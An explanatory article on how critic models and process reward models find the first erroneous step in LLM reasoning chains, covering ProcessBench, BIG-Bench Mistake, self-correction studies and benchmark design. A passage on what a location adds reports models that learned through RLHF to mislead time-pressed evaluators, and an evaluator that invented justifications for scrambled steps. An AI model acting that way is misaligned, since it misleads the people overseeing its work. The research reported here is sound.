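# Locating the first erroneous step in a reasoning chain with critic models and process reward models

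## What the first erroneous step is and why it is worth finding

A large language model usually writes out its working before it answers a hard problem. This working is called a reasoning chain when it is divided into numbered steps, each of which builds on the problem and the steps before it. The model that writes the chain is called the generator. Writing in steps helps models solve more problems, but one false step can make a long solution wrong, because the generator builds later steps on the mistake. The flawed chain can still read as smoothly as a correct one.

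Researchers use other models to check such chains, and these checkers differ mainly in what they return. An outcome reward model returns one judgement on the whole solution. Developers train it on solutions marked right or wrong, usually by comparing the final answer with an answer key. A process reward model (PRM) returns a score for each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their outcome model also produced a number after every step, but it estimated whether the final answer would be right, while the PRM estimated whether the work so far was right. A critic is a language model, prompted or trained, that reads the chain and describes in words where it goes wrong. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, that numerical scores fit easily into training but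 are hard to interpret, while written critiques explain more but may need extra processing before a training algorithm can use them.

### The task

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions whose errors human experts located. The task is to take a problem P and a solution with steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ and output a single number i. This number is the index of the earliest step with an error, or −1 if every step is correct. Counting starts from zero, so "step 2" is the third step.

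One of their test cases asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568° (n is now the unknown angle, not the number of steps). Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, wrote the solution, which runs as follows:

- **s₀:** Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos θ = cos(θ + 360°k) for any integer k.
- **s₁:** 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- **s₂:** Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
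- **s₃:** Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This leads to n = 28, which is wrong because cos 208° is about −0.883 and cos 28° is about +0.883. Steps 0 and 1 are right. Step 2 assumes that cos(180° − θ) equals cos θ, when it equals −cos θ. For example, cos 30° is √3/2 and cos 150° is −√3/2. Step 3 is valid trigonometry, but the sign is already wrong. The solution should have used cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152°. Cosine decreases steadily between 0° and 180°, so n = 152 is the only correct answer in that range.

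The correct output for this chain is 2. A PRM that works well should give high scores to steps 0 and 1 and a low score to step 2. An outcome reward model should give the whole solution a low score, without showing why. Zheng and colleagues also print a critique of this chain by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from November 2024. The critique accepted the reduction to 208°, expressed uncertainty about the claimed symmetry, tested it at 30° and returned 2.

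### Why only the first error counts

Step 3 of the cosine solution is hard to grade because it is true on its own but carries a false premise towards a false answer. Zheng and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a step finds x = 2 when x should be 3 and the later steps apply valid algebra to the wrong number. One grader could mark those later steps correct and another could mark them wrong without either making a mistake. For this reason, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the correctness of steps after an error "ill-defined" in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

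Their way around the problem is to label the chain up to each step instead of labelling the step by itself. Let yₜ be 1 if there is an error anywhere in steps s₀ to sₜ, and 0 if there is none. Adding more steps cannot remove an error from what came before, so yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ: once the label turns to 1, it stays there. The cosine solution gets 0, 0, 1, 1. The first erroneous step is the one at which the label changes, and the chain as a whole is flawed exactly when the last label is 1. A checker that can find the change has therefore also decided whether the chain is sound. (The scheme assumes a chain that runs straight on. Chains that double back and correct themselves need some extra treatment.)

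There is also a practical reason to record the first error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps at OpenAI and chose to supervise only up to the first incorrect one. They point out that, without an answer key, labellers have to find a solution's first mistake to judge it, so recording its location takes little extra work. Annotators for Uesato and colleagues had also marked the first major mistake, and every later step counted as incorrect.

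Labelling only the first error loses information. If a chain contains two unrelated mistakes, the second goes unlabelled until someone repairs the first. The first error also isn't always the one that made the answer wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of solutions to hard physics questions, because they consider judging which error did the most damage less reliable than spotting the first false statement.

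### What counts as an error

Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators four kinds of error to look for:

- **Mathematical errors:** wrong calculations, faulty algebra or a misapplied formula.
- **Logical errors:** invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions.
- **Conceptual errors:** a misunderstanding of the problem or of a mathematical idea.
- **Completeness errors:** a missing condition, constraint or justification that the solution needs in order to be valid.

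The list is a guide and does not cover every error. Annotators could also rely on their own expertise, and they did not have to name the type of error, since sorting errors reliably proved impractical. For example, the false identity in the cosine solution is both a wrong formula and a misunderstanding of how cosine is symmetric.

Definitions differ on the fourth kind. Yeadon and colleagues count a step as erroneous only if it commits to a false claim, so an unsupported but plausible claim or an omitted proof does not count. Trying an approach, finding it inadequate and dropping it is not an error under their rules, but a false statement made along the way is. If a chain skipped a needed proof at step 4 but contained no false claims, it would have an error at step 4 in ProcessBench and none in the physics study, so error rates from the two are not directly comparable.

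### Why a correct answer is not enough

Many problems can be checked more easily by comparing the final answer with the key. This would have shown that the cosine solution was wrong, but not that the error was in step 2. It also misses bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer, which can happen in very simple problems. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, gives an example from school arithmetic. Asked for (−8) − (−5), some students reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that "it's negative", so the answer is −3. That is correct, but the same reasoning fails on (−5) − (−8), which is 3.

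Model-written solutions can also reach the correct final answer despite containing an error. Zheng and colleagues drew problems from four existing collections and had experts read a fixed number of solutions with correct final answers from each. The share containing an error rose steeply with problem difficulty.

| Problem collection | Level | Right-answer solutions read | With an error | Share |
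|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

On the hardest collection, then, a correct answer was almost no evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. These figures are dated in one respect, because the solutions came from open Qwen and Llama models from 2024, some of them very small. The experts also discarded solutions they could not agree on, about 30% of the total, and it is unclear how this affected the shares.

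On the available evidence, more recent generators do better. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately difficult collection. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. Most of these errors did little harm. Eight occurred in an abandoned line of exploration or were repaired before the end, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect what the question asked for. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these answered a question about whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violin is muted. The model's solution gave an argument that an amplitude falls, which is a different quantity, and answered "down". The frequency does fall, so the answer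 was right by luck. The lower error rate partly reflects the narrower definition of an error, and 24 cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that a flawed step behind a correct answer from a current model is often minor and only sometimes invalidates the argument.

How a generator is trained also affects how often it reaches right answers through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that when reinforcement learning rewarded a 70-billion-parameter model only for correct final answers, 19.8% of its right-answer solutions to GSM8K contained a wrong step. The rate was 3.4% for their best model, which first learned to imitate human-written solutions and then trained against a reward model. The 19.8% figure is uncertain, as it falls to 7.9% if both raters had to see the error and rises to 31.7% if only one did. Still, the higher rate makes sense, because rewarding only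 the final answer gives full credit to flawed reasoning that reaches it by luck.

Models that grade reasoning can take the same shortcut. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a model evaluator that solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and gave full marks to a solution whose steps were scrambled. In another case, the evaluator identified the reversed order but invented a justification for it.

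### What a location adds

Human raters can also be misled by a persuasive wrong solution when they judge it as a whole. Nearly every line of the cosine solution survives a spot check, and a rater in a hurry may well approve it. If training rewards approval, the generator learns to produce solutions that raters approve, whether or not they are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this in two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-Coder. After training on a stand-in for human approval, the models were hardly more often correct, but evaluators with three to ten minutes per item accepted wrong outputs more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs. Some of the new arguments contained subtle causal fallacies. Newer user studies provide weaker evidence of the same problem. Palod,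 Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers of which half were wrong. People accepted 57.3% of the bare answers and 66.0% of those accompanied by a supporting argument, though much of the increase came from accepting more correct answers. Raters also can't simply choose the format they prefer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that their 50 participants preferred solutions laid out as plans or subproblems but located errors better in plain step-by-step chains.

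A rater asked for the first erroneous step must commit to a particular line, which someone else can then check, instead of giving a general impression. The answer is also more useful for training. Lightman and colleagues describe the difficulty of training on whole-solution labels as one of credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution is to blame. An outcome reward model trained only on the label "wrong" has to infer where solutions go wrong. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so one more "wrong" label adds little information. The label "2" on the cosine solution, by contrast, means that the first two steps were fine and the third was not.

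Locating the first error matters most where there is no answer key, as in research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

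## Finding the error compared with fixing it

A model could be good at finding errors but bad at fixing them, or the reverse. Most early work measured both abilities together as "self-correction", in which a model answers, reviews its answer and answers again, and the researcher checks whether the second answer is better. When it isn't, the researcher can't tell whether the model missed the mistake or noticed it and failed to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They asked models to locate the first erroneous step, and in a second experiment they gave the generator the true location and let it try again from there. Both claims in the title need checking against what they measured and against the models released since.

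### The mistake-finding test

Tyen and colleagues built the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset from 2,186 reasoning chains by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model from 2023. The problems come from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap with each other, deducing an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets (Dyck languages). PaLM 2 often failed at these deliberately simple tasks, but a reader needs no expertise to see where a chain goes wrong.

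One chain sorts the words *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* alphabetically. Its first three steps compare the words' first letters, then the second letters of the two words that begin with p. The first error is in the fourth step, which lists *credulity*, *phone*, *ponderosa* and leaves out *hypochlorite*. The fifth step still gives all four words in the right order, so the chain's answer is correct despite the error.

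For four of the tasks, the researchers took 300 chains each, 255 with a wrong answer and 45 with a right one. At least three people read each chain as far as its first incorrect step, and the majority decided the label. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). For the 986 bracket chains, a program did most of the labelling by comparing each step with the correct one. The high agreement shows that people find the task clear, but it can't be compared with the models' scores, because the annotators' majority vote is the answer key.

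Tyen and colleagues tested five models from 2023 with three kinds of prompt, each of which included three worked examples:

- **Whole chain:** the model reads the entire chain and outputs the number of the first incorrect step, or "No" if there is none.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the chain up to one step and answers yes or no on whether that step is correct. This repeats for every step, and the first "No" gives the location.
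- **Step by step with reasoning:** as above, but the model writes out a check of the step before it answers.

GPT-4 did best, averaging 52.87% over the five tasks when it judged each step without written reasoning. It averaged 43.40% when it wrote out its reasoning for each step, and 39.80% when it judged whole chains. GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed below 15% with every prompt. The effect of written reasoning varied widely by task. It raised GPT-4's score from 65.33% to 90.67% on swapped objects, but lowered it from 67.67% to 10.33% on deducing an order.

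Checking each step separately also made the models worse at recognising sound chains. On the bracket task, GPT-4 accepted 98.41% of sound chains when it read them whole, 78.57% when it judged step by step, and only 13.79% when it reasoned about each step. Its accuracy on flawed chains rose over the same three prompts, from 7.37% to 40.81% and then 43.91%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that the model rejects more sound chains because each separate judgement is another chance to report a mistake. If a model wrongly rejects each correct step with probability p, independently each time, a sound chain of n steps passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bracket chains average 24.5 steps, so a 1% false alarm rate per step would reduce the share of sound chains accepted to 78%, and an 8% rate would reduce it to 13%. With five-step chains, 95% would still pass at the 1% rate.

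False alarms on sound chains barely lower a critic's overall score, because most chains in the dataset are flawed. The figures for sound chains are also rough. The task of deducing an order, for example, includes only six sound chains.

### Repairing from a known location

The second experiment used a procedure called backtracking, in which PaLM 2 Unicorn repaired its own chains:

1. The generator writes a chain at temperature 0, a setting at which it always picks the likeliest next word.
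2. If the labels show no error, the chain stays as it is.
3. If there is an error, the procedure cuts the chain just before the first erroneous step.
4. The generator writes that step again at temperature 1, which adds randomness. It gets up to eight attempts to produce a step that differs from the old one.
5. The generator completes the chain from the new step at temperature 0.

In the sorting example, the generator would keep the three steps that compare letters and write a new fourth step. As a control, Tyen and colleagues also restarted chains from randomly chosen locations. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for chains whose original answer was wrong and for those whose original answer was right.

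| Task | Wrong answers, true location | Right answers, true location | Wrong answers, random location | Right answers, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | +23.53 | −11.11 | +11.76 | −15.56 |
| Swapped objects | +43.92 | −6.67 | +20.39 | −6.67 |
| Deducing an order | +36.86 | −11.43 | +21.57 | −13.33 |
| Arithmetic | +18.04 | 0.00 | +10.59 | −8.89 |
| Brackets | +18.06 | −6.82 | +5.16 | −15.91 |

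Restarting from the true error location rescued between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random one. It is less clear whether this shows skill at correcting errors, because the generator got no description of the error and no instruction to fix anything. It received the same prompt and opening steps as before, then resampled with the old step ruled out. Part of the benefit comes from sampling again, which is why random restarts also rescued some answers. The generator can avoid the error if it restarts at or before that step, but after a later restart it builds on the mistake again.

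Most wrong answers also stayed wrong even when PaLM 2 was given the true error location, including more than half on swapped objects and more than four in five on arithmetic and brackets. The new step could be wrong too, or PaLM 2 could make another mistake later, and the experiment allowed only one round of correction. Tyen and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2 reached the right answer on a second attempt that started from correct steps. They later added "given the error location" to their title, which made it more accurate, but "can sometimes correct" would fit the evidence better.

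### When repair pays

Backtracking can turn a right answer into a wrong one when the chain behind it contains an error. If the generator reached the right answer despite the error, by luck or by a later correction, as in the sorting example, restarting discards that answer. Whether repair is worthwhile therefore depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

Let a be the generator's initial accuracy, G the share of wrong answers that repair puts right, and L the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after repair is

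a − L·a + G·(1 − a).

This is higher than a only when G·(1 − a) is greater than L·a, which means

a < G / (G + L).

On the swapped-objects task, repair at the true error location corrects 43.92% of wrong answers (G) and spoils 6.67% of right ones (L), so the break-even starting accuracy is 43.92 / 50.59, or about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a generator starting at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. With random locations, the break-even on the same task drops to about 75%. With true locations, it is about 76% for deducing an order, 73% for brackets and 68% for word sorting. Arithmetic has no break-even because repair spoiled no right answers there.

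These break-even points are approximate because the 6.67% loss is three chains out of 45. With two lost chains, the 87% break-even point would have been 91%, and with four it would have been 83%. The formula also assumes that G and L stay the same when the generator changes, and they probably don't. A stronger generator may have fewer right answers that rest on a flawed step, so it would lose less. But the problems it still gets wrong are likely to be harder, so it may also gain less.

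Tyen and colleagues also simulated imperfect critics, which gave the true location some of the time and a wrong one otherwise, to see how accurate a real critic would have to be. For most tasks, the gain rate exceeded the loss rate once the critic was right about 60 to 70% of the time. When G equals L, the break-even is 50%, so the 60 to 70% threshold applies to a generator that gets half its answers right, and a better generator needs a better critic. GPT-4's best average was 52.87%, below this threshold, although it passed 60% on swapped objects and on deducing an order.

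The researchers also trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller relative of Unicorn, as a critic, each time training it on four of the tasks and testing it on the fifth. It scored between 6.00% (deducing an order) and 37.67% (swapped objects), well below the threshold. It beat Unicorn's whole-chain scores on four of the five tasks, which suggests that some skill at finding errors carries over to new kinds of problem. However, whole chains gave Unicorn its lowest scores on most tasks, and the small critic beat Unicorn's best prompt for each task on only three.

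### Self-correction with and without outside help

Without a location or an answer key, a model has to decide for itself what to change. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this a month before Tyen and colleagues did. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer, and then answered again using the review. In one version, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, as some earlier studies had. In this version, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, and GPT-4 improved from 95.5% to 97.5%.

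Without the answer key, accuracy fell after two rounds of review, to 74.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 89.0% for GPT-4. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test look plausible, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards another option. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, including one that said the answer might be correct or incorrect, and none raised its accuracy.

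The break-even point explains much of this. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at the first attempt, leaving nine to fix. Even if it had fixed all nine, spoiling ten of the correct answers would have lowered its score. The answer key kept it from changing those 191 answers, and the label "no error" did the same for sound chains in Tyen and colleagues' experiment. Both studies therefore point to the same weakness in the models of 2023, which were not good enough at recognizing which answers and chains to leave unchanged.

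Huang and colleagues also insist that any repair method be compared with repeated sampling that uses the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, debate among copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Tyen and colleagues' random restarts control for the benefit of a second attempt, but they did not compare backtracking with a majority vote using equal computation. Their figures therefore don't show whether backtracking to a known error is the best use of the extra computation.

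### The same error in a user's message

A model may also fail to correct itself for a reason that has little to do with ability. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025, since revised), Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. The model continued from the error in the first case and replied to the message in the second. Tsui then counted how often the model gave the correct final answer.

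The test has three parts. The first has trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into solutions to GSM8K problems. The third uses real errors from PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions that Lightman and colleagues had people label. The table shows average accuracy across 14 open models from 2024 and 2025. None was run as a reasoning model, which is a model trained to think at length before it answers.

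| Source of the error | Items | In the model's own turn | In the model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 286 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Errors inserted into GSM8K solutions | 1,313 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Genuine errors from PRM800K | 448 | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui defines the "blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of a model's accuracy on its own errors to its accuracy on a user's errors. It averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from May 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. On trivial errors, it corrected 99.7% of those in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn.

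Adding the word "Wait" removed most of the gap even though it contains no information about the error, so these models often had the ability to recover and did not use it. Tsui traces this to training data. The median number of words such as "Wait" or "However" is zero in typical collections of example answers, because people write and prefer polished answers. Among collections written by reasoning models, the median is 30 in one and 170 in another. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 5,306 chains written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%.

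However, the large gap comes from errors that other models or a script produced and Tsui planted. Three small models from 2024 reached the right answer in only 6.1% to 9.9% of cases when a user's message contained their own natural errors from ProcessBench, and the range was similar on a second collection. Moving an error into the user's message therefore helped little when the model had made the error itself, perhaps because a model that makes an error often lacks what it needs to recognise it. The test also scores the final answer rather than whether the model locates the error, so a model can pass by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem from scratch.

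### Newer models and the same chains

Reasoning models have considerably weakened the first half of the slogan, that LLMs cannot find reasoning errors. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a more difficult successor to an older set of reasoning tests, reused the bracket chains from BIG-Bench Mistake. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o found the right location, or correctly reported no error, in 8.0% of the 200 chains. Two reasoning models from January 2025 did far better, with 56.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for o3-mini. When o3-mini picked the wrong step in a flawed chain, 98.7% of its picks came after the true error, compared with 96.8% for GPT-4o. In these cases, both models usually missed the first mistake and noticed a later one, and they rarely rejected a sound step before the error. The benchmark's word-sorting task also includes error finding, but the paper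 reports a single score for that and for sorting in an altered alphabet, so the score does not isolate either skill.

A year later, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran newer models on all five original tasks. They compared the newer models' scores with GPT-4's whole-chain scores, which overstates the progress. The table instead uses GPT-4's best score across its three prompts for each task.

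| Task | GPT-4 (2023), best prompt | QwQ-32B (March 2025) | o3 (April 2025) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44.3% | 53.2% | 64.3% | 50.7% |
| Swapped objects | 90.7% | 94.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Deducing an order | 67.7% | 66.9% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Brackets | 44.3% | 66.7% | 88.7% | 73.5% |

o3 averages 83.7%, compared with 52.87% for GPT-4 with its best single prompt. That is above the 60 to 70% at which repair began to help in the simulation, and newer models may well do better. But generators have also improved, which raises the accuracy a critic needs. A generator with 95% accuracy gains from repair only if G is more than 19 times L, so its critic must leave almost all right answers unchanged.

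Finding an error and fixing it also remain separate abilities. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model from January 2025, located the error in only 25.0% of the chains about deducing an order in von Recum and colleagues' test. When Tsui gave it the 294 flawed chains from the same task, it reached the right answer 90.5% of the time if the error was in a user's message, and 69.4% if it was in the model's own turn. The two studies used different prompts, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. A model that can solve the problem doesn't need to know where someone else's solution went wrong, so its corrected answer doesn't tell a person which step to distrust.

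Reasoning models also repair many errors while they are still writing. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them. Von Recum and colleagues took chains that had led nine open models to correct answers, inserted a false step or a made-up fact partway through, and let each model continue. Almost all of the models usually still reached the right answer. QwQ-32B's accuracy stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps with some reasoning between them, though a single wrong step made its chains about 16% longer. Doubt seems to help models recover, as in the "Wait" experiment. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the chain so far, the paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any inserted error.

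The conditions in that experiment favoured recovery, since every model could already solve every problem and the errors were inserted from outside. Recovery is harder when the mistake comes early. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that errors in a reasoning model's first step can substantially lower its final accuracy, and von Recum and colleagues found that errors inserted earlier did more damage.

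Locating errors remains difficult outside these simple text tasks. In *PRISM-Bench* (2025), which uses reasoning chains about visual puzzles, GPT-5 (August 2025) found the first error in 52.6% of cases when it answered without written reasoning. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Its strongest critic, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, judged 81.6% of steps correctly in March 2026 but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. According to the study, this is probably because an early mistake causes further ones, and it is easier to see that a later step is wrong than to find the original mistake.

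## Building a test set and scoring a critic

A critic's score depends partly on choices made in building the test, including how to cut solutions into steps, whose errors to use, who labels them and what counts as wrong. ProcessBench (Zheng and colleagues, December 2024) is the usual point of comparison, and three tests from 2025 made different choices. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in correct solutions. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a test built from reasoning models' long chains of thought. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used experts to grade proofs by some of the strongest models of the time.

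| Test set | Released | Size | Source of the errors | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | December 2024 | 3,400 solutions | Natural, from 12 open models | First error only |
| PRMBench | January 2025 | 6,216 problems, 83,456 step labels | Planted by GPT-4o | Every step |
| DeltaBench | February 2025 | 1,236 long chains | Natural, from three reasoning models | Every section |
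| Hard2Verify | October 2025 | 200 proofs, 1,860 steps | Natural, from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Every step |

### Cutting a solution into steps

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is at blank lines, but generators use blank lines differently. In ProcessBench, some generators put them around every displayed formula, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from September 2024, insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer had changed. The resulting solutions average between five and nine steps, depending on problem difficulty.

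Step size affects how hard the test is. A critic will pick the right step more often in a chain cut into five long steps than in the same chain cut into fifteen, because it has fewer to choose from, but its answer also locates the error less precisely. Scores for exact location are therefore hard to compare between tests that cut their chains differently.

Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write so much. The chains in DeltaBench average 4,418 tokens (words or pieces of words), and splitting them at blank lines produces many steps, some of them trivial. He et al. had GPT-4 group these steps into sections, each covering one subtask, with an average of 16 sections per chain and a maximum of 53. Pandit et al. avoided the problem by telling the generators to mark their own steps, and they discarded proofs that had only a few long, dense steps.

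### Natural and planted errors

ProcessBench contains errors that twelve Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, made while trying to solve problems. It sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from each of four problem collections. Many of the solutions with right answers contained a flawed step, so the finished test has 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 sound ones.

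Planting errors takes less work than finding natural ones, because the builder already knows where they are. Song and colleagues started with fully correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a particular kind of error. They could then measure separately how critics handle each kind, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and rules used in a field where they don't apply. Two of their nine categories cover redundant and circular steps, which waste effort but need not be false. Another category consists of 165 alternative correct solutions and tests whether a critic rejects an unfamiliar method.

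One of their items shows what can go wrong with planting. The problem asks for the product

(1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8),

and the chain correctly reduces it to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then inserted a detour through the formula for the *sum* of two sines, which is no help with a product. The labels place the first error at step 8, where the chain proposes this formula. But the formula, which step 9 states, is true. The first false statement comes in step 12, which in effect evaluates 2 sin(π/4) cos(π/8) as √2, when it is about 1.31. The chain then notes that the detour doesn't help and gives the right answer, 1/8. Under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, which exempt abandoned approaches, the correct location would be step 12. The chain's last step also mentions "the mistake", a clue that most natural errors lack.

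Five volunteers checked a tenth of the PRMBench items and judged the planted change correct and reasonable in more than 92% of them. If the rest are similar, up to 8% of the items, or roughly 500, could have a questionable error. Pandit and colleagues also object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. A critic could learn to spot the errors GPT-4o plants and still miss those it makes when solving problems itself.

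Their test uses natural errors from much stronger generators than those in ProcessBench. They gave 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the resulting proofs. In 78.5% of the items the problem is open-ended, so there is no short answer for a critic to recognise, compared with 10.3% of ProcessBench by their count. The accuracy rates they report imply that 42 of the 200 proofs were sound throughout and 158 were flawed.

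DeltaBench also has natural errors, from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and it covers programming, science and general reasoning as well as mathematics. To keep annotators from spending time on sound chains, He and colleagues first used automatic checks to pick out chains that probably contained an error. This makes sense for a test of critics, but the share of flawed chains in DeltaBench therefore doesn't show how often those models make errors. The same is true of ProcessBench, because it has a fixed quota of wrong answers.

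### Who labels the steps, and how often they agree

The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination, but many still hesitated over harder problems they weren't sure how to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions and answers, but told them to check every step of the model's solution anyway. Three experts read each chain. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, until three agreed. The researchers discarded chains on which no three of the five agreed, as well as the few (under 1%) whose final answer didn't match the key but in which the experts found no error. In all, they discarded about 30% of the chains.

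The table shows how much agreement there was on the chains that remained.

| Problem collection | Flawed chains: first three agreed | Flawed chains: needed five | Sound chains: first three agreed | Sound chains: needed five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

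When a chain needed five experts, two of them disagreed with the official label. This happened with more than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH chains. Across the whole test set, the first three experts agreed on about two thirds of the chains that were kept, and on a little under half of all the chains they read, including the discarded ones.

Experts were likely to disagree more about flawed chains, since there is only one way to say that a chain is sound and there are many steps at which to place an error. But the labels for hard problems are still majority verdicts, and some are probably wrong, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also discarded the chains that divided experts, which are likely to be the ones with subtle or debatable errors, so a critic's score on the remaining 70% probably overstates how well it would do on the full set.

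Physics solutions gave a similar result. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a solution contained an error 85.9% of the time, but they agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. The main study compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. When the physicists and the debate both identified a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and these rulings produced 16 of the 24 labels for right answers with flawed reasoning. People agreed far more often on the simple word puzzles of BIG-Bench Mistake, so the difficulty comes mostly from the material. On hard problems, a critic that names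 a neighbouring step may be doing about as well as a person, so a "within one step" score is worth reporting alongside the exact one.

More labour can improve the labels. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, and put each proof through one round of grading and three of review. On average, grading took 90 minutes per proof and review another 63, for a total of over 500 hours, or about 15 minutes per step. At that rate per proof, labelling a test set the size of ProcessBench would take more than 8,000 hours.

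Reference solutions make labelling faster, but they can also mislead. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely had a reference answer that was wrong or unphysical. They also told seven critic models that a flawed chain's wrong answer was certified correct, and the share of flawed chains the models flagged fell by 65.9 percentage points. When they gave the models a false answer alongside a sound chain, flagging rose by 58.0 points, and in 82.9% of the newly flagged cases the model blamed a step inside the reasoning. Nobody has measured whether ProcessBench's experts were swayed in the same way. ProcessBench guards against this effect in the critics by showing them the problem and the solution but no reference answer.

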